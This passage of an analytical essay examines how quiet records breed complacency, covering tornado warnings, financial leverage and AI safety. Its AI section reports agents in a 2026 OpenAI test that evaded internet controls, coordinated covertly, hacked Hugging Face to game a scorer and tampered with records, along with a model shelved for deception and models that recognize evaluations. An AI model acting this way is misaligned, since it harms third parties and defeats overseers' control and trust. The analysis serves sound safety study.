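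The surveys may also have measured false alarm rates poorly. Lim and colleagues used five years of records, and about 30 percent of their participants lived in counties where every warning had been false. Some counties had few warnings, and if 75 percent of warnings are false in the long run, a county with only four has about a one in three chance that all of them will be false. Errors like this could hide a real effect of false alarms.

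However, false alarms may not have caused the effect that Simmons and Sutter found. The Southeast has many false warnings but also many mobile homes, which give little protection from a tornado. A regression can separate these influences only if researchers measure them well.

People may also not regard an official false alarm as a mistake. In Trainor's survey, 41 percent defined a false alarm as a justified warning of something that then did not happen, while 35 percent defined it as a warning issued without good reason. Lim and colleagues found that people felt more relief and gratitude after a false alarm, but no more anger. Someone who thinks a tornado nearly formed may take the next warning more seriously, much like a person who sees a near miss as a sign of vulnerability.

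Watanabe and colleagues found that false alarms discouraged evacuation less among people who felt positive about them. They suggest encouraging the public to treat false alarms as evacuation drills. Their survey cannot show whether this would work, because the people who felt positive may have been more willing to evacuate anyway.

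## Long quiet periods in financial markets

A financial crisis can become more likely when people feel safe, whereas a tornado is no more likely to form because people have stopped believing the warnings. After several years without large losses, banks lend more easily and investors borrow more to buy shares, bonds and houses. The extra debt makes any later fall in prices more damaging. Engineers may also trim a safety margin after repeated successes, but in a market thousands of people can reduce theirs at once, and one borrower's forced sale lowers the value of what the others own.

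### Minsky's three kinds of borrower

The American economist Hyman Minsky argued that prosperity makes an economy fragile. *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (Minsky, 1992) sorts borrowers by whether their income covers their debts. A hedge borrower can pay the interest and the principal from income. A speculative borrower can pay the interest but has to borrow again to repay the principal. A Ponzi borrower cannot pay even the interest from income and has to borrow more or sell assets. The term comes from the swindler Charles Ponzi, but it does not imply that the borrower is dishonest.

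Suppose three firms each owe $100,000, and this year each has to repay $10,000 of it plus interest.

| Income available for debts | At 5% interest ($5,000) | At 9% interest ($9,000) |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | Hedge | Hedge |
| $8,000 | Speculative | Ponzi |
| $3,000 | Ponzi, $2,000 short of the interest | Ponzi, $6,000 short of the interest |

The second firm becomes a Ponzi borrower without doing anything differently. Minsky thought this could happen across an economy when a central bank raises interest rates to fight inflation. Borrowers who run short of cash then have to sell assets, and if many sell together, prices collapse.

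Minsky summarized his hypothesis in two "theorems". The first is that an economy is stable under some ways of financing and unstable under others. The second is that it moves from stable to unstable financing during long periods of prosperity, as speculative and Ponzi borrowers replace hedge borrowers. In his model, companies' total profits depend on how much companies invest, so an investment boom funded by loans produces the profits that repay earlier loans. Lenders see a good repayment record, but some of those repayments depend on the boom and will stop when it ends.

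He did not prove the paper's theorems. He offered past crises as evidence, which raises the same problem as accident inquiries. He also did not say how long prosperity has to last before the economy becomes unstable.

### How an unchanged risk limit allows more borrowing

Many financial institutions limit their risk with a measure called value at risk, the loss that they expect to exceed only rarely, such as 1 percent of the time. If returns follow a bell curve, that loss is about 2.33 times the volatility, meaning the standard deviation of returns. A bank that wants its capital to cover the loss has to obey this rule:

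2.33 × volatility × assets ≤ capital

The table shows what the rule allows a bank with capital of 10.

| | Volatility of 10% | Volatility of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Largest assets allowed | 43 | 86 |
| Loss if prices fall 15% | 6.4 | 12.9 |
| Capital after the fall | 3.6 | None, with 2.9 still owed |
| Fall that would use up all the capital | 23% | 12% |

If volatility has really halved, the second bank is no more reckless than the first, because large falls are rarer and each bank has a 1 percent chance of losing all its capital. But banks estimate volatility from past prices, which are a kind of track record. If true volatility is still 10 percent and the recent calm was luck, the second bank's chance of losing all its capital is about 12 percent.

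The rule also forces banks to sell when the calm ends. Suppose prices fall by only 5 percent and measured volatility returns to 10 percent. The bank with assets of 86 loses 4.3 of its capital and has to sell about 57 of its remaining 82 in assets. The bank with assets of 43 has to sell only about 7. If many banks follow similar rules, their sales lower prices and raise volatility, which forces more sales. The economists Adrian and Shin found that institutions' leverage, or assets relative to their own capital, can rise during booms, and they attributed this to risk management of this kind (cited in Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer, 2018, *Learning from History*).

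A similar process worries central banks today. In a March 2026 speech published by the Bank for International Settlements, Bank of Canada governor Tiff Macklem discussed hedge funds that buy government bonds with borrowed money. Roughly half of these loans worldwide last only overnight. Lenders can protect themselves by lending less than the bonds are worth, a discount called a "haircut", but more than 80 percent of the time they lend the full value or more. Macklem worried that a jump in volatility would make lenders demand larger haircuts. With a 1 percent haircut, a fund with $2 of its own money can hold $200 in bonds. If the haircut rose to 2 percent, it could hold only $100 and would have to sell half its bonds.

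In the value-at-risk example, the bank doubled its assets without breaking or relaxing its rule. This is drift, but not normalization of deviance as Vaughan described it, because nobody accepted anything that the bank's own standard had ruled out. A researcher who only checked whether written criteria had been loosened would miss this drift.

Borrowing can make quiet periods dangerous even when nobody misjudges volatility. In a model by Brunnermeier and Sannikov (2014), financial institutions respond to smaller shocks from the rest of the economy by borrowing more. These smaller shocks then do more damage because indebted institutions have to sell assets while others are selling too. A severe crisis can therefore become more likely as ordinary risk falls, a result they called the "volatility paradox".

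### Volatility and banking crises since 1800

Danielsson and his colleagues tested whether calm markets come before crises. They collected inflation-adjusted monthly share prices from 60 countries between 1800 and 2010, though only the United States and Britain had data for the whole period. The sample contained 3,700 country-years and 259 banking crises from a database by Reinhart and Rogoff. It included countries whether or not they had a crisis, so it avoids the main weakness of accident inquiries.

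Normal volatility differs between countries and changes over decades, so Danielsson and colleagues estimated a slowly moving trend for each country, using only data available at the time. They averaged how far volatility had been above or below that trend over the previous five years. They then used logistic regression to estimate the chance that a crisis would begin, adjusting for income per person, inflation, government debt and the quality of political institutions.

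After these adjustments, unusually low volatility predicted crises, but the overall level of volatility did not. When volatility averaged one percentage point below trend for five years, the annual chance of a crisis was about one percentage point higher. This is a large difference, because a typical rich country has about a 2.7 percent chance of a banking crisis each year. The effect was smaller when the researchers averaged volatility over one year (0.64 points), two years (0.68) or ten years (0.84). They suggest that people need a few years of calm to change their expectations, but that after a longer period low volatility seems normal and no longer encourages them to take extra risk.

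Danielsson and colleagues also tested whether borrowing rises after calm periods, as Minsky's hypothesis requires. In data on credit from 37 countries since the 1960s and on leverage from 31 countries since the 1980s, both tended to be unusually high after long periods of low volatility. The rise in leverage remained after they adjusted for the amount of lending in the economy. These results make it less likely that the link between calm and crises is a coincidence, though another cause, such as a general economic boom, could still produce calm, borrowing and crises together.

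The relationship between calm markets and crises does not appear in every sample. Danielsson and colleagues found none before the First World War, when few people owned shares and most banks were partnerships. They also found none in 24 rich countries from 1967 to 2006, which they attribute to the small number of crises in that sample. They did not show that calm is more dangerous than turbulence. Their estimate for high volatility was too imprecise to be significant after adjustments, so they could not rule out an effect as large as that of low volatility.

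Low volatility is also a poor guide to when a crisis will come. Given one year in which a crisis began and one in which none did, a ranking based only on low volatility would rate the crisis year as riskier 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. But crises are so rare that most warnings would be false. In 1,000 country-years with 27 crises, a regulator who wanted to catch 70 percent of them would correctly warn of 19 and give about 308 false alarms, under the same bell-curve assumption. A warning would raise the chance of a crisis that year from 2.7 to about 6 percent. This could justify requiring banks to hold more capital, but an investor who sold everything at each warning would usually be selling in a year when no crisis began.

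### The Great Moderation

The best-known quiet period began in the mid-1980s. Ben Bernanke, then a governor of the US Federal Reserve and later its chair, described it in a February 2004 speech, *The Great Moderation*. He reported that the variability of quarterly growth in American output had fallen by half since the mid-1980s, and that of inflation by about two-thirds. The country had had only two recessions since 1984, both fairly mild, compared with four in the 15 years before.

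Bernanke considered three explanations for the calm. The economy might have become better at absorbing shocks, for example because computers helped companies manage their inventories. Central banks might have made better decisions. Or the shocks might have been smaller, which would make the calm mostly good luck. Bernanke pointed out that if it was luck, there would be "no particular reason" to expect the calm to continue.

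Bernanke thought better policy deserved more credit than other economists gave it. In standard theory, a central bank that already makes the best possible decisions can steady inflation only by letting output vary more. If oil prices jump, for example, higher interest rates hold down inflation but reduce output further. Yet inflation and output had both become steadier, so either conditions had improved or earlier policy had been poor. Bernanke argued that policy in the 1970s had been poor. Before 1979 the Federal Reserve typically raised interest rates by less than the rise in inflation, which made borrowing cheaper in real terms just when prices were rising fastest. Afterwards it raised rates by more than the rise in inflation.

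The evidence for luck was also substantial. The economists Stock and Watson simulated the years after 1984 as if the Federal Reserve had kept its earlier policies, and found that inflation would have been worse but output almost as steady. *Recent U.S. Macroeconomic Stability* (Ahmed, Levin and Wilson, 2004) also attributed much of the decline in output volatility to smaller shocks. Bernanke replied that good policy can look like luck in such studies. He argued that when people trust a central bank to control inflation, companies pass on less of a rise in oil prices, so a statistician measures a smaller shock. He admitted that researchers had not thoroughly tested this idea and that the debate was "very much open".

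Others were more confident. According to MR Online's *Bernanke and "The Great Moderation" Four Years Later*, the economist Robert Lucas declared in 2003 that the "central problem of depression-prevention" had "been solved, for all practical purposes." The article also presents Bernanke as saying that monetary policy could eliminate volatility, but he had said that policy would never achieve as much stability as a complete understanding of the economy would allow.

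The global financial crisis of 2008 made Lucas's statement look badly overconfident, although a defender could say that governments did prevent a second Great Depression. The crisis also showed that steady growth and inflation did not mean banks were safe. Bernanke had listed the growing "depth and sophistication of financial markets" among the changes that might have made the economy more stable, but did not discuss how much banks and households were borrowing. Twenty years of data were enough to show that ordinary fluctuations had become smaller, but they were weak evidence about rare disasters. A country that averages one banking crisis every 37 years has a 58 percent chance of avoiding one for 20 years.

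The crisis did not refute the claim that better policy had helped to steady the economy, because one disaster cannot show how much of the earlier calm was luck. A later commentary, *Bernanke and "The Great Moderation" in Hindsight*, suggests that luck played a large part ("In retrospect, luck looms large, no?"), but judging the claim by what happened next risks hindsight bias. Economists still disagree about whether the Great Moderation ended in 2008 or continued with the crisis as an anomaly, according to a summary from EPFL, a Swiss university.

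The period from 1985 to 2006 also doesn't fit the low-volatility theory perfectly. Economic output was steady, but Danielsson and colleagues found that share prices in their sample were on average more volatile than in any of the earlier periods they compared. American markets, however, were calm just before the crisis. Within those two decades, spells of volatility below a country's own trend still predicted banking crises.

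If policy really has made the economy steadier, some additional borrowing is reasonable, just as a household with a more secure income can afford a larger mortgage. Minsky accepted that governments had made a collapse like that of 1929–33 less likely by supporting profits and rescuing lenders. Borrowing becomes dangerous when it grows by more than the improvement justifies. People cannot easily tell when that has happened, because until a large shock arrives, stability due to good policy looks the same as stability due to luck.

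### Calm markets in 2025 and 2026

Central banks and international institutions have recently warned that markets were too calm. BIS's *Quarterly Review, September 2025* reported that investors were "shrugging off" trade conflicts, with American shares at record highs. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) wrote in October that the apparent calm "masks a degree of complacency". By December, spells of volatility had interrupted the optimism, but BIS's *Quarterly Review, December 2025* still described share prices and other valuations as historically high.

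War broke out in Iran on February 28, 2026, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut off about a tenth of the world's oil supply. Global share prices fell 9 percent by the end of March, then recovered. According to the BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026*, published in June, investors' expectations of volatility had almost returned to their prewar level, and companies with weak credit were again paying unusually little extra interest to borrow. The BIS contrasted this "benign view" with continuing uncertainty about inflation and damaged oil facilities, but also cited the growth that investors expected from AI spending as a reason for confidence.

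There is some support for reading this episode as a sign of either resilience or vulnerability. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in April that the global financial system had "proved resilient in the face of extraordinary shocks". In the same speech she said that before crises "optimism overrides caution" and borrowing builds up. The system survived a real test, but share prices fell only about half as much as they did after the United States raised tariffs in 2025, when they dropped 19 percent. Its survival is weak evidence of what would happen in a much larger fall.

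The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2026) therefore advised policymakers to judge risk by leverage and institutions' reliance on short-term loans as well as by recent market performance. This is the financial equivalent of measuring the safety margin rather than only counting safe flights. By that measure, risk had increased by July, when the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described a "significant rise" in hedge funds' leverage in stock markets. Good company earnings explained part of the increase in share prices. But because the market contained more borrowed money, its recovery in the spring is weaker evidence that it could withstand the next shock.

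## AI incidents that stopped short of catastrophe

Unlike financial regulators, who can measure how much borrowed money a market contains, AI companies have no agreed way to measure how close a model is to causing serious harm. Preventing that harm therefore depends heavily on how the companies respond to smaller failures.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models worked as agents, able to take a long series of actions on a computer without a person directing each step. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around controls on their internet access, communicated with one another without permission, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

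The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes a separate investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study the risks of AI. They found that the agents already had a way to produce answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to make the automated scorer accept those answers as legitimately found. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which was unnecessary because OpenAI's scorer did not check how they had found the answers.

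The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's August technical report. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data or its products. The incident did harm, so it was only partly a near miss, but the harm stayed small largely because the agents were looking for information about a test. Agents with the same skills and a different goal could have done much more. Some agents refused to join in, and one called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning, but hundreds of others went ahead.

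Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were safe. OpenAI learned on July 20 that its agents were responsible for the break-in.

### Earlier warnings

The table lists the main warnings at OpenAI before it found out.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | Leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how significant this was |
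| June 27 | A security alert, which responders traced to agents taking the test | Staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| July 4–5 | Agents overloaded an internal service, and responders found that someone had taken control of it | Repairs and new restrictions, then a restart of testing on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security alert about unusual activity | An end to the test and a wider investigation |

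The June decision resembles the first step in Vaughan's sequence, because people noticed an anomaly, looked into it and let the work continue. However, nothing indicates that OpenAI formally changed a standard to allow the anomaly. Structural secrecy fits the record better, because the responders in June knew that the agents were passing messages to one another, but the leaders who handled the July failure did not understand that this was happening or why it mattered.

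In July OpenAI repaired the weakness in its software rather than accept it, but the agents' behavior had not changed, and they were back on the internet a day after testing resumed. NASA had similarly repaired the shuttle's tiles without fixing the foam that struck them. OpenAI has since acknowledged that such behavior does not always fit neatly into its categories of safety and security incidents.

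OpenAI wrote in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in a post on the same day it wrote that they "should have". Staff recorded the warnings at the time, but outsiders can't judge the decision to continue in June without knowing what the staff were thinking and how many similar alerts had been harmless. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the company's account, criticizes the account for including essentially none of the employees' reasoning.

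The independent investigation does not fill this gap. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying the models' behavior. According to Forlini, OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, so they did not cover the warnings of May and June. The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* that METR has called for independent investigations of root causes. Outsiders have nothing on OpenAI comparable to the interview transcripts Vaughan used.

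### How OpenAI classified the incident and what it changed

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", an interpretation that is open to challenge. The company's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, defines its formal risk categories. A model that reaches the High threshold for a dangerous capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

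AI safety experts thought the incident showed that OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level for hacking, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. In August OpenAI assigned that level to Astra, an unreleased model that it said had not been involved. Its technical report later disclosed that another model in Astra's family had taken part in the activity on OpenAI's own network on July 19, but not in the attack on Hugging Face.

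OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra*. The company also extended automated monitoring to all training by trial and error and all testing in which its more capable models use tools. The monitors examine the models' written reasoning and actions, and need about 20 percent as much computing power as the work they monitor.

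When the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page staff. OpenAI expects the staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the burden of proof from June, when the test went on because nobody saw a need to stop it. Each pause interrupts expensive work, so frequent false alarms could weaken the rule, as they weaken responses to alarms in hospitals.

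OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favorable, because the company improved its monitor using what it learned from the same incident.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it kept to the scope users had authorized and the other of whether it reported what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra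 Launch Over Safety Concerns*). The agents in July had shown both faults, going far outside their tasks and tampering with records of their actions.

This is good evidence that OpenAI could put a test result ahead of a launch date, at least when an embarrassing incident was two months old. Nobody will find out whether the model would have done harm, but the decision was reasonable given what the company knew. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*. Whether the standard held depends on how that model did on the same two evaluations. A company that compares each model only with the previous one could also accept a series of small declines, much as NASA accepted any erosion within its experience.

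### Trusting agents because nothing has gone wrong

The security researcher Johann Rehberger argued in late 2025 that people and companies using AI agents also treat the output of these systems as reliable, although it isn't, and check it less because it caused no trouble last time. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison applies this argument to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as a web page. He asks whether anyone will care about these attacks before they cause serious economic harm.

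Uneventful use is especially poor evidence that a system is safe from attackers. If an assistant has handled 1,000 ordinary emails without a serious mistake, the 3/n rule puts the upper limit on its failure rate at 0.3 percent, but only for ordinary emails. The user can learn almost nothing from that record about how the assistant would handle an email written to deceive it.

Rehberger's argument is plausible, but he offers no measurements to support it. A user who approves every agent action without looking has abandoned a standard only if they used to review those actions. Researchers could test for this by recording how often the same people review an agent's actions over several months, and whether they start reviewing less without evidence that the agent has improved.

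### Four mechanisms from earlier disasters

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies are predisposed to drift toward failure however capable their models become, and could do so while completing every safety procedure. They took four mechanisms from disaster research, illustrated them with Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, and looked for each in AI companies.

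| Mechanism | Earlier example | Proposed equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Challenger's delayed launch schedule | Competition among companies, and between the United States and China |
| False assurance from past success | Shuttle flights that survived eroded seals | Treating good test scores and uneventful releases as proof of safety |
| Structural secrecy | Informal fixes at Three Mile Island that nobody reported or analyzed | Safety teams' concerns that do not reach the people who decide on a release |
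| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees who did much of the safety analysis for the FAA | Companies that write, test and enforce their own safety policies |

The evidence for these equivalents is uneven. OpenAI's framework is a clear example of self-enforcement, because an internal group recommends safeguards and the company's own leaders approve or reject them, with oversight from a board committee. The warnings of May and June fit structural secrecy. But Barkett and colleagues also claim that people at AI companies who urge caution now carry the burden of proof. Three of the four works they cite in support were published between 2014 and 2018, before the current competition began, so they can't show what happens inside these companies. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a counterexample.

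Barkett and colleagues acknowledge limits to their case. A drift into failure can be fully documented only after the failure, and they write that "consistency is not proof". Staff departures and policy revisions could also come from organizations that are learning under difficult conditions. AI anomalies are also harder to define. An engineer can measure how deeply a seal has eroded, but people may disagree about whether a model's odd behavior is a warning or normal. Barkett and colleagues concede that AI companies know far more about this danger than NASA or Boeing did, but doubt that awareness is enough.

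### What prompts a change in safety policy

Barkett and colleagues propose studying successive versions of companies' safety policies to distinguish learning from normalization. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety information, and thresholds should become more precise or stricter. If they are normalizing danger, revisions should follow competitors' moves, the language should become more permissive, and clauses that allow adjustments for competition should become more entrenched.

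OpenAI's April 2025 revision has features of both. The company added reports on how it would verify its safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. But it also added a provision that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. Barkett and colleagues would expect such a provision from normalization, although it only allows OpenAI to loosen its requirements and does not itself loosen them.

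The changes of August 2026 look more like learning, because they made OpenAI's practice stricter and followed an incident and new evidence about Astra's abilities. However, the company told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that OpenAI's existing framework already committed it to pausing at the Critical threshold. The pause therefore shows OpenAI following its policy more than revising it.

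By contrast, the rival company Anthropic rolled back a promise in February 2026 to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios quotes a justification about what would follow if a single developer paused. By the proposed test, a more permissive rule that refers to competitors points to normalization. But the test can't easily distinguish normalization from a sincere belief that pausing alone would leave the world less safe, and if a company holds that belief, its competitors' behavior is also safety information.

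The timing of a revision is also weak evidence of its cause. If rival companies released major models at random, one every two weeks on average, 88 percent of revisions would come within 30 days after a release even if the two were unrelated. Researchers would need to compare the stated reasons and the direction of many revisions, and a handful from two companies is too few to favor either explanation.

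### What companies have to report

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers must report critical safety incidents to the authorities within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Both laws also require developers to publish safety frameworks. New York's requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices fit California's law and European rules.

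These deadlines would not have helped much in July, because OpenAI announced its role the day after discovering it. The damaging delay came earlier, while the company did not know what its agents were doing.

The word "critical" also leaves out many warnings. As enacted in 2025, California's law covers a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, which the Hugging Face incident did not. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to bring out such behavior and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The July incident might have qualified under that clause, but the company would first have had to decide that it did. GPT-6.1 Astra's poor test results probably would not have qualified.

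Barkett and colleagues recommend anonymous, no-fault reporting modeled on NASA's system for aviation. Such reporting could collect smaller warnings that fall below the legal threshold, such as the alert of June 27. But anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, because only a few companies build the most advanced models and a detailed report could easily reveal its source.

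## What a quiet deployment record says about more capable AI

AI companies have had serious incidents, but none has been a catastrophe. Some people take this as a reason to expect that future systems will be safe too. Their argument has three premises:

1. People have used AI systems on a vast scale.
2. Nothing catastrophic has happened.
3. The next system will be similar enough to earlier ones for their record to apply to it.

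They conclude that the next system is probably safe, even though it is more capable. People seldom state the third premise, but Barkett and colleagues believe that AI companies rely on it in practice.

### Learning by releasing

A defender of the argument can cite iterative deployment as a reason the quiet should continue. In this approach, a company releases a series of gradually more capable models and uses its experience with each to make the next one safer. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) made this one of the company's principles. A commenter on *On OpenAI’s Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes OpenAI's reasoning that steady progress gives people time to adapt and gives developers feedback about risks. If so, faults should appear while they are still small.

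OpenAI has some evidence for this. When a model built for long tasks caused incidents inside the company, OpenAI stopped using it and turned the failures into tests. Doing better on those tests led to safer behavior in actual use.

Defences can improve as well. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) describes how the internet enabled computer worms that did billions of dollars of damage. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving browsers and fixing software faster, and governments did not restrict computers. For years, anyone has been able to get automated tools that find flaws far faster than people can, and defenders became their main users. The essay acknowledges that the change was painful, with 15-year-olds able to bring down major websites for a time, and it does not expect a smooth transition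 with AI either.

Some past alarms also proved overstated. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, point out that many people thought AI was about to manipulate elections, but this had not happened. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some of the loudest voices in 2023 and 2024 called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, counts a wave of alarm about once a year since 2023.

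These failed predictions are a reason to trust the next alarming prediction less, but also a reason to distrust reassuring ones. Narayanan and Kapoor note that most observers did not expect the harm chatbots did by flattering vulnerable users.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a detailed case for expecting AI's risks to be gradual and manageable. They compared AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy because organizations adapt slowly. They also argued that an AI system has to perform reliably in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

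*AI as Normal Technology* describes catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developer's or user's intent and does enormous harm, as a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the risk is above zero and that research might settle the question. Its example is an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements ruled it out. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to putting such risks in a separate category and then giving them low priority. The asteroid example supports this objection, because astronomers resolved the uncertainty by continuing to measure rather than waiting to see whether it hit.

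After the Hugging Face incident, Kapoor and Narayanan revised their position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026). They wrote that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as hacking. The first concession matters most here because the agents in July did their damage during a test, so customers' caution about adopting new systems could not have stopped them.

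Kapoor and Narayanan still think the incidents support their "continuity hypothesis", because the agents' behavior became public while the agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding it. But people find badly hidden behavior first, and any behavior that agents hid well would be missing from the record. The incidents therefore show that some dangerous behavior is discovered early, but not that most of it is.

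Neither Kapoor and Narayanan nor OpenAI now argues that a quiet record is enough. Kapoor and Narayanan want companies to be liable for what their agents do and to invest more in AI control, meaning security measures that limit the damage if an agent misbehaves.

OpenAI's position has changed more. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, had criticized the company's safety statement for favoring release unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That standard would put the burden of proof on those who urge caution. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment*” objected that if superintelligence might cause human extinction, uncertainty is a reason to wait. By September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* held that developers should have to document their safety measures before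 continuing any trial-and-error training of their most advanced models. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

### What a very large number of uses rules out

By the 3/n rule, a million uneventful uses put the upper limit on the rate of harmful events at about three per million uses. If people used the system 1.2 billion times a week, that limit would allow about 3,600 harmful events a week.

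A longer quiet record lowers the upper limit on the event rate. If all 1.2 billion uses in one week were uneventful, the limit would fall to one event in 400 million uses, which still allows three events in the following week. A quiet period of any length rules out only an average of more than about three events in the next period with the same amount of use. A quiet record is good evidence against common faults, such as a chatbot that often gives dangerous medical advice, but much weaker evidence against a fault that would be disastrous if it occurred even once.

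The four years without an AI catastrophe since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 do little to show whether the risk is closer to 4 percent a year or 0.1 percent. The chance of four such years would have been 85 percent at the higher risk and 99.6 percent at the lower one.

The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every event. If people noticed only one in ten, a million uses with no reported events would be consistent with a rate as high as 30 per million, or 36,000 events a week in the example. Some AI incidents have been discovered late. Kapoor and Narayanan report that more cases emerged in September of OpenAI's agents breaking out of their tests, including some agents that had used an old wiki to exchange messages. The record also includes much ordinary harm. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) states that AI safety incidents now affect millions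 of users worldwide.

### Copies that fail together

The 3/n rule treats each use as an independent trial, but millions of people may be using copies of the same model, with the same faults. Suppose a million copies run every day and each has a one in a million chance of failing that day. The table compares failures with separate causes to failures that all come from one shared fault.

| | Separate causes | One shared fault |
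|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures a day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of 1,000 days with no failures | Practically zero | 99.9% |
| Failures on a bad day | Five or six | One million |

A long quiet record is strong evidence against scattered failures, which would have shown up within days, but almost no evidence against a fault that every copy shares and that appears only in rare conditions, such as a new kind of attack.

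Real systems fall between these extremes. Hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but others refused. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in their original essay that if one AI agent controlled almost every consumer device, its misbehavior could destroy data on a catastrophic scale. They regarded such concentration as a bigger problem than AI accidents and recommended spreading control. Spreading control would reduce the danger of a shared fault only if the separate systems did not all run on the same model.

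### Whether the old record applies to a new model

A track record applies to the same system used in the same way. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for hacking because the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level. Earlier models may have behaved well partly because they could not do such things, so their record is poor evidence of what Astra would do. A model can also become more dangerous without gaining any new ability, if people let it work unsupervised for longer or if criminals start using it.

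Even a small chance that the old record does not apply can account for most of the risk. Suppose a developer is 90 percent sure that a new model resembles the old ones. If it does, the risk of disaster is one in a million, and if it doesn't, the risk is one in 1,000. The overall risk is then about one in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the 10 percent chance that the model is different. Ten times as many incident-free uses of the old models would barely change that figure, so the developer would have to study the new model instead.

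Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, expects a "phase shift" when models move beyond human intelligence, according to Reed (2026). In his view, AI companies' plans for controlling such models could work, but nobody has a strong argument that they will. If he is right about the shift, experience with earlier models will be least useful for managing the models that pose the greatest risk.

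Earlier models are still useful evidence, because developers build new ones with similar methods. Defenders of the argument could test the third premise by using each model's failures to predict how often the next one will fail. If those predictions stayed accurate over several generations, including some with important new abilities, that would be a good reason to rely on the record. Barkett and colleagues recommend treating past releases as "precedent rather than proof".

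### Models that recognize a test

Developers can test a new model before release instead of relying on the record of earlier ones, but the model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one from a test and one from real use, the best model would rate the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent for random guessing.

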